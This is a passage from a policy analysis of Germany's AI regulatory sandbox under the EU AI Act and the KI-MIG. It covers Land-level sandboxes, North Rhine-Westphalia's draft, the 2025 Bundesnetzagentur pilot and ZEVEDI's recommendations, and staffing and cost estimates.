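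The government argued that innovation is speeding up and that many new products conflict with existing rules or face great legal uncertainty. Reallabore would let people try these products for a limited time with the authorities present, according to the Bundestag committee's report of 24 June 2026. In the committee, the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the act, Die Linke voted against it, and the AfD and the Greens abstained.

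Menhard (2026) wrote in *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, an article on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the act contradicts democratic principles, scientific standards and transparency. She also reported that the coalition hopes the act will speed up the digitalisation of public administration.

The democratic objection has some basis in § 3. Parliament makes the rules, but a ministry or Land authority decides when a public body may depart from them, and the Bundestag receives its first report on the act three years after it takes effect. However, parliament itself would have granted this power, and the clause excludes substantive law, which limits what the executive can do with it. Rules on procedure and responsibilities can still protect people, for example by determining which office must examine a case.

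The general clause sets weak scientific standards for evaluating trials. The ministry responsible for a rule reviews the trial together with the body that ran it and the National Regulatory Control Council (Normenkontrollrat), an independent body that advises on the cost of legislation. The act doesn't require an outside evaluator or a comparison with places where the normal rule applied. The digital identity wallet clause is stricter and calls for an evaluation using scientific methods.

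The transparency rules are mixed. A public body must publish the scope of a § 3 trial before it begins. Under the special clauses, the authority and the participants can send their findings to the economics ministry if they all agree, and the ministry publishes them unless a participant objects. The AI sandbox has a similar weakness, since exit reports become public only with the provider's consent.

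Publishing a trial's findings matters because they can also show that rules are too lax. One example in a podcast with the legal scholar Buchheim, produced by ZEVEDI, a research centre for responsible digitalisation, was an AI drone system for border surveillance. If the public learned that a developer was testing such a system, it might decide that it did not want it, but confidential findings cannot prompt that debate.

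### What the Länder may do

The AI Act allows additional sandboxes at regional and local level. In its statement of 27 March 2026 on the KI-MIG, the Bundesrat asked for an express power for the Länder to run AI sandboxes. The Bundestag did not add one and left § 13(1) as it was in the government's bill. The Bundesrat nevertheless let the law pass on 10 July without calling the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two chambers (Landesregierung Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Mecklenburg-Vorpommern*, 2026).

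Section 13(1) does not exclude the Länder, because other competent national authorities may also run AI sandboxes. A Land authority that checks lifts is a competent authority, as is the one that a Land designates for AI in its own administration. A Land economics ministry or business development agency normally is not. It could advise start-ups, but they would not get the legal benefits of an AI sandbox.

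It is less clear how far a qualifying Land authority may go beyond its own field. An authority that regulates lifts, for example, could hardly give reliable guidance on recruitment software. An express power could have settled whether a Land may open one sandbox for all kinds of AI.

Not all Länder want a larger role. In its comments on the KI-MIG, Hesse supported concentrating powers at the Bundesnetzagentur, on condition that the agency build up enough staff and expertise. Hesse expected the agency to interpret its role in a way that favours innovation. The state's digital ministry was a partner in the 2025 pilot project covered in ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* (2026).

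In evidence on the KI-MIG given for the appliedAI Institute in March, Fetic (2026) warned that the large number of authorities must not lead to structurally different interpretations of the AI Act. Additional sandboxes increase that risk because each produces guidance that companies will rely on. The Commission's common rules and the non-binding exchange at the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre can only partly reduce the risk.

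### North Rhine-Westphalia's draft

North Rhine-Westphalia wants to be the first German state with its own AI sandbox under the AI Act. The legal scholar Jonas Botta examined its draft in *Gerangel im Sandkasten* on 4 November 2026. He considered the plan right in principle but expected the draft to cause disputes over responsibility and produce legal uncertainty rather than innovation.

A Land might want its own sandbox partly for access to medical data. Voogt reported in *NRW ermöglicht KI-Reallabore* (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger) that large amounts of data would become available to find the right treatment for patients with brain tumours. The article may not concern the same draft, but the example fits Article 59 because that exception applies only inside an AI sandbox. A Land with its own sandbox could decide how much capacity to give such projects.

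The plan is separate from the Land's experimentation law. The Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen's bill, the *Erstes Gesetz zur Entlastung von Bürgern und Wirtschaft in NRW*, would work like an experimentation clause, exempting municipalities from certain rules on a trial basis until the end of 2031.

Botta first objects that the draft separates supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance. Suppose the Land's sandbox authority advises a Cologne company on its recruitment software and writes a favourable exit report. The Bundesnetzagentur, which later supervises the software, could still reach a different conclusion, and the company would then have spent months following guidance that did not settle its question. The objection is consistent with Botta's evidence to the Bundestag in March, in which Botta (2026) recommended that the Bundesnetzagentur do most of the enforcement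 and welcomed the aim of applying the Act as uniformly as possible.

Under the North Rhine-Westphalian draft, the agency that gives advice in the sandbox is not the one that later supervises the finished system. The Bundesnetzagentur's federal sandbox has the same problem when BaFin or a Land product authority is the later supervisor, so this separation alone does not make the draft unusual. But a private company with recruitment software can avoid the problem by choosing the federal sandbox, because the Bundesnetzagentur would both advise it and later supervise its system.

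Separation also has an advantage, since companies may speak more openly to an authority that will not police them later. The appliedAI Institute has recommended separating market surveillance units from innovation units. Doing this within a single agency would keep legal interpretation in one place without giving enforcement staff every sandbox file. A second authority at Land level seems a worse way to gain the same openness, unless it brings specialist knowledge or involves the later supervisor from the start.

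His second objection is that the draft divides data protection supervision without recognisable benefit. Because protection from GDPR fines depends on the responsible authority's involvement, a company would have to find out which authority covers each part of its data processing. If it relied on guidance from the wrong one, it might still be fined. The problem would be greatest for a hospital project that combines patient records with a private developer's software, because it involves both a public and a private body.

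## The 2025 pilot and the steps toward a working sandbox

In May 2025, fourteen months before the KI-MIG took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur, the BfDI and Hesse's digital ministry began a joint pilot to find out how an AI sandbox would work in practice. The pilot lasted seven months, including a sandbox phase of about five months, and involved two companies developing medical products. The Bundesnetzagentur has since announced a sandbox of its own, but there is no confirmation that it had opened by early December 2026.

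### How the simulation worked

The authorities drew up a schedule for each company in place of a sandbox plan and worked through it. The project leads met regularly to compare their experience. They also interviewed sandbox experts, set up a round table with other German Reallabor projects and consulted trade associations, researchers and other federal and Land authorities. At the end, each company received an exit report that recorded the steps taken and the authorities' recommendations.

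The main practical result was a roadmap for medical devices that contain high-risk AI. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), the roadmap shows how the AI Act and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation work together during development. Both laws require risk management and technical documentation, so a company that deals with them separately may do some of the work twice.

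The Hessian justice ministry, the research centre hessian.AI, an AI innovation lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub supported the project. ZEVEDI did the accompanying research and wrote the final report, which is dated January 2026 and came out in March. The Hessian digital ministry, one of the pilot's three organisers, also funds ZEVEDI. The report acknowledges the pilot's main gaps, but its conclusion that the simulation was productive in every respect calls for some caution. It contains no survey of the two companies and no figures on time or money saved.

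### What the pilot could not show

Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it could use with legal certainty. No technical testing took place, and the work shifted to legal questions, especially where the AI Act overlaps with medical device law and the GDPR. The pilot therefore offers little guidance on how an authority should supervise model training, protect a shared data environment or stop a test that becomes dangerous. It also provides no practical experience of reusing personal data under Article 59.

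The companies could not gain the legal benefits of a real sandbox either, because Germany had not yet named its AI Act authorities. In its March 2026 statement, the Bundesnetzagentur said an exit report and written proof of activities may significantly speed up the conformity assessment. The pilot did not test this plausible claim, because neither product was close to an assessment.

Two medical products are also a narrow sample. They suited a test of cooperation between authorities, because a medical device authority will usually supervise such products later. Recruitment software, which the Bundesnetzagentur itself will supervise, would have raised different questions. The data protection partner was the BfDI, but Land data protection authorities supervise most private companies. ZEVEDI lists none of these Land authorities among the partners or supporters.

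### Choosing suitable projects

ZEVEDI's central recommendation is to select projects carefully. A project should raise a legal uncertainty that seriously hinders innovation, that other companies also want resolved, and that the applicant cannot easily settle by hiring a lawyer. A start-up whose product exposes an unclear boundary between the AI Act and medical device law might qualify, but one that merely wants an introduction to the Act would not.

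ZEVEDI also recommends looking at the following points:

- **Maturity:** The company should have planning documents, technical documentation and testable software with AI components, but still be able to change the product.
- **Data:** The authority should establish before admission whether suitable test data are available.
- **Business case:** A business plan may be needed to judge the project's relevance to the market and society.
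- **Staff:** The company's contacts need the authority, knowledge and time to work on the project.
- **Mix of participants:** Small firms have priority, but the authorities may also need projects from larger, experienced companies to learn enough about the market.

The pilot's own projects would probably have failed the data test. ZEVEDI would address this by letting companies enter at different stages, with a different focus at each. An early project could examine whether a product is legally feasible, while a later one could concentrate on final technical tests. This seems better than a single maturity threshold, because companies can change a design more easily when they get advice early. But it would make projects harder to compare when places are scarce.

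The Bundesnetzagentur similarly concluded that a structured maturity model would make supervision more efficient and help authorities assign the right legal and technical experts. It favours projects that have high innovation potential and a wide range of possible uses, and that raise unresolved questions about the AI Act, often in combination with other laws. Its statement does not define the stages of the model or explain how to weigh the criteria.

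The appliedAI Institute proposed similar priorities, but social benefit plays a smaller part in ZEVEDI's findings. Those findings also allow selection to follow industrial policy priorities, as long as participants gain no unjustified competitive advantage.

### Guidance, confidentiality and procedure

A sandbox can help a company work out which risk class its system falls into and redesign the project if it wants a different one, for example by dropping a function that would make the product high-risk. The authority only explains what regulators expect and does not act as the company's lawyer. Companies often hope for more, so ZEVEDI advises authorities to make this limit clear before a project starts.

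An important benefit of the pilot for the companies was access to a network of experts and information about which authority was responsible for what. ZEVEDI considers this knowledge a sandbox's most important resource, although the staff also need technical AI expertise. That finding is credible given how Germany divides supervision, and building this knowledge does not require expensive equipment.

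The companies were particularly concerned about confidentiality. ZEVEDI recommends settling how information will be protected before they disclose trade secrets, and suggests a standard confidentiality agreement and secure data rooms. Such an agreement could not override the authorities' power to exchange information under § 9(5) of the KI-MIG, so participants would still need to know what information might reach enforcement staff.

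The exit report should be ready quickly and come with a summary suitable for publication. ZEVEDI's own recommendations go further and propose a short, anonymised public version for every case. Companies may agree to this more readily than to publishing the full report. In a small market, though, removing the company's name may not hide its identity.

ZEVEDI also advises against a rigid sequence of steps, because companies take part voluntarily and are unlikely to accept paperwork that does not fit their project. It recommends standard processes and templates that leave enough room for adaptation, which it calls a "routine of flexibility". The Commission's later rules favour common templates, so the Bundesnetzagentur may have less freedom over documents than the pilot's organisers had, but it can still adapt the content and pace of the work.

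### Questions the pilot left open

One unresolved problem is competition between companies. If the agency helps a company work out how to document an unusual medical AI system, a rival may later ask for help with the same task. Passing on what the agency learned could reveal the first company's secrets, but if the agency withholds everything, the rival has to solve the same problem again and the sandbox produces little general knowledge. ZEVEDI calls for legal safeguards and continuous market monitoring but does not offer a rule for such cases. Publishing general guidance after each project would reduce the advantage of being first.

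Cooperation between sandboxes also needs clearer arrangements. Some German facilities with "Reallabor" in their name offer technical testing or business support rather than supervision under the AI Act. ZEVEDI asks whether the national sandbox should have its own test environment or use those of its partners, and when it should refer a company elsewhere. The sandboxes could divide the work by specialism or region, or form a hierarchy. The Bundesnetzagentur has promised to share the pilot's findings with the Länder to help establish more AI sandboxes, such as the one in North Rhine-Westphalia that Botta examined.

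It is also unclear how lessons would reach lawmakers. The EU and the federal parliament make the relevant laws, while many market surveillance authorities belong to the Länder. ZEVEDI suggests regular, perhaps quarterly, policy briefs that combine lessons from several similar cases. It also proposes measuring how long projects take, whether other companies can reuse the guidance, how satisfied participants are and what the authorities learn. The Bundesnetzagentur could use these measures when developing the performance indicators that the Bundestag requested for the agency's advisory services.

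### Whether the real sandbox is open

The Bundesnetzagentur's most recent dated statement about its sandbox is a press release of 29 July 2026, the day the KI-MIG took effect. The agency described establishing a sandbox as the core of its support for innovation and emphasised access for small and medium-sized companies (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The release does not include an opening date, the names of any participants or instructions for applying.

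The agency's undated English web pages do not fill these gaps. On its sandbox page, the Bundesnetzagentur explains what an AI sandbox is for but gives no selection criteria or application procedure, and parts of the page are out of date. On 3 November 2026, the start page of its *AI Act* section did not mention an open sandbox, a call for applications or any participants. This is weak evidence that the sandbox was still closed, because the start page was also outdated and described the agency as "currently set to play a key role" more than three months after it had taken on that role.

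The sandbox's status in December 2026 is therefore unconfirmed. The March statement refers readers to a separate German page for more information, and interested companies can check there for a call for applications. The legal deadline is now 2 August 2027, so the Bundesnetzagentur has not missed it.

Companies can already prepare to apply, because the Commission's selection criteria apply whether or not the agency adds its own. Judging from the pilot, a convincing application would contain a specific unresolved legal question, an explanation of why the answer matters to others, and evidence that the company has the necessary documents and data.

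### The AI Service Desk

The Bundesnetzagentur already runs an AI Service Desk, separate from the sandbox, which offers general information to companies, authorities and other organisations, with a focus on small firms and start-ups. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the service includes an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level, information on European guidelines and codes of practice, and help with building AI literacy (the knowledge staff need to use AI competently).

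A company that is unsure whether the AI Act covers its customer-service chatbot can start there without applying for a place, but it gets none of the legal benefits of a sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur says that the information on its AI web pages is non-binding and that only national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU can give binding interpretations of the Act.

The Service Desk could complement the sandbox by handling routine questions, which would leave the sandbox staff more time for difficult ones. ZEVEDI warned against running the sandbox as a general advice centre and recommended directing companies to other services when these suit them better. The Service Desk does not by itself fulfil Germany's duty to open a sandbox.

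### Staff and money

The explanatory memorandum to the government's bill of 9 March 2026 puts the cost of the sandbox at about €2.54 million a year, of which €2.2 million is for non-staff costs and about €342,000 for staff. The government expected the work to take 319,680 minutes (5,328 hours) a year. The memorandum does not convert this time into posts, but its figures for other tasks imply 96,000 minutes per post, which gives about 3.3 posts for the sandbox. At the same rate, the agency's tasks in the bill add up to the government's total of 43 posts, including administrative support.

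The main tasks compare as follows, with posts calculated at that rate:

| Task of the Bundesnetzagentur | Posts | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Market surveillance (§ 2) | 17.8 | €5.80 million |
| Complaints (§ 8) | 5.8 | €0.43 million |
| Real-world tests outside the sandbox (§ 14) | 5.8 | €0.54 million |
| Coordination centre (§ 5) | 4.0 | €0.43 million |
| AI sandbox (§ 13) | 3.3 | €2.54 million |
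| General guidance and training (§ 12) | 1.9 | €0.18 million |

The sandbox would have fewer staff than the supervision of real-world tests outside it, but a much larger budget for other costs. The memorandum does not break down the €2.2 million, but it mentions that the need for outside experts may fall as the agency builds up its own knowledge, which suggests that much of the money is for these experts.

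The estimate covers only regulatory guidance and assumes that the agency will not provide technical infrastructure or data. A participant that lacks computing power or suitable test data would therefore have to find them elsewhere. The pilot's companies had this problem with data. Unless the agency arranges access to outside test facilities, its sandbox may also concentrate on legal questions.

No one has estimated how many companies the sandbox could support. If it took ten projects a year, the staff would have about 530 hours for each, or roughly thirteen weeks of one person's full-time work. That time would also have to cover selecting applicants, coordinating with other authorities and writing reports. The staff might manage ten intensive projects with outside help, but probably not several dozen.

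The government describes 2026 to 2030 as a first phase of setting up and trying out the sandbox. It plans to revise the estimate of non-staff costs afterwards, taking into account the number of participants and whether the sandbox also supports tests in real-world conditions. This phase does not extend the EU deadline. The figures are estimates rather than approved spending.

Data protection work could become another bottleneck. The bill estimates that the BfDI will need 4.6 additional posts for general cooperation under § 9, such as joint guidance and discussion of difficult cases. It does not list assessing sandbox projects under Article 59 among the reasons for these posts.

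In August 2026, Tagesspiegel Background reported that the federal government planned no additional posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's services and platforms area, despite a very large gap between its staffing and the calculated need (Moraht, 2026). The article, *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, counts the AI Act among the agency's growing responsibilities, alongside the Digital Services Act and the Data Act. The report raised further doubts about the agency's capacity, but a shortage in that area does not mean that the 43 AI posts, or the roughly three for the sandbox, are missing. It is unclear how many of these posts the agency has filled.
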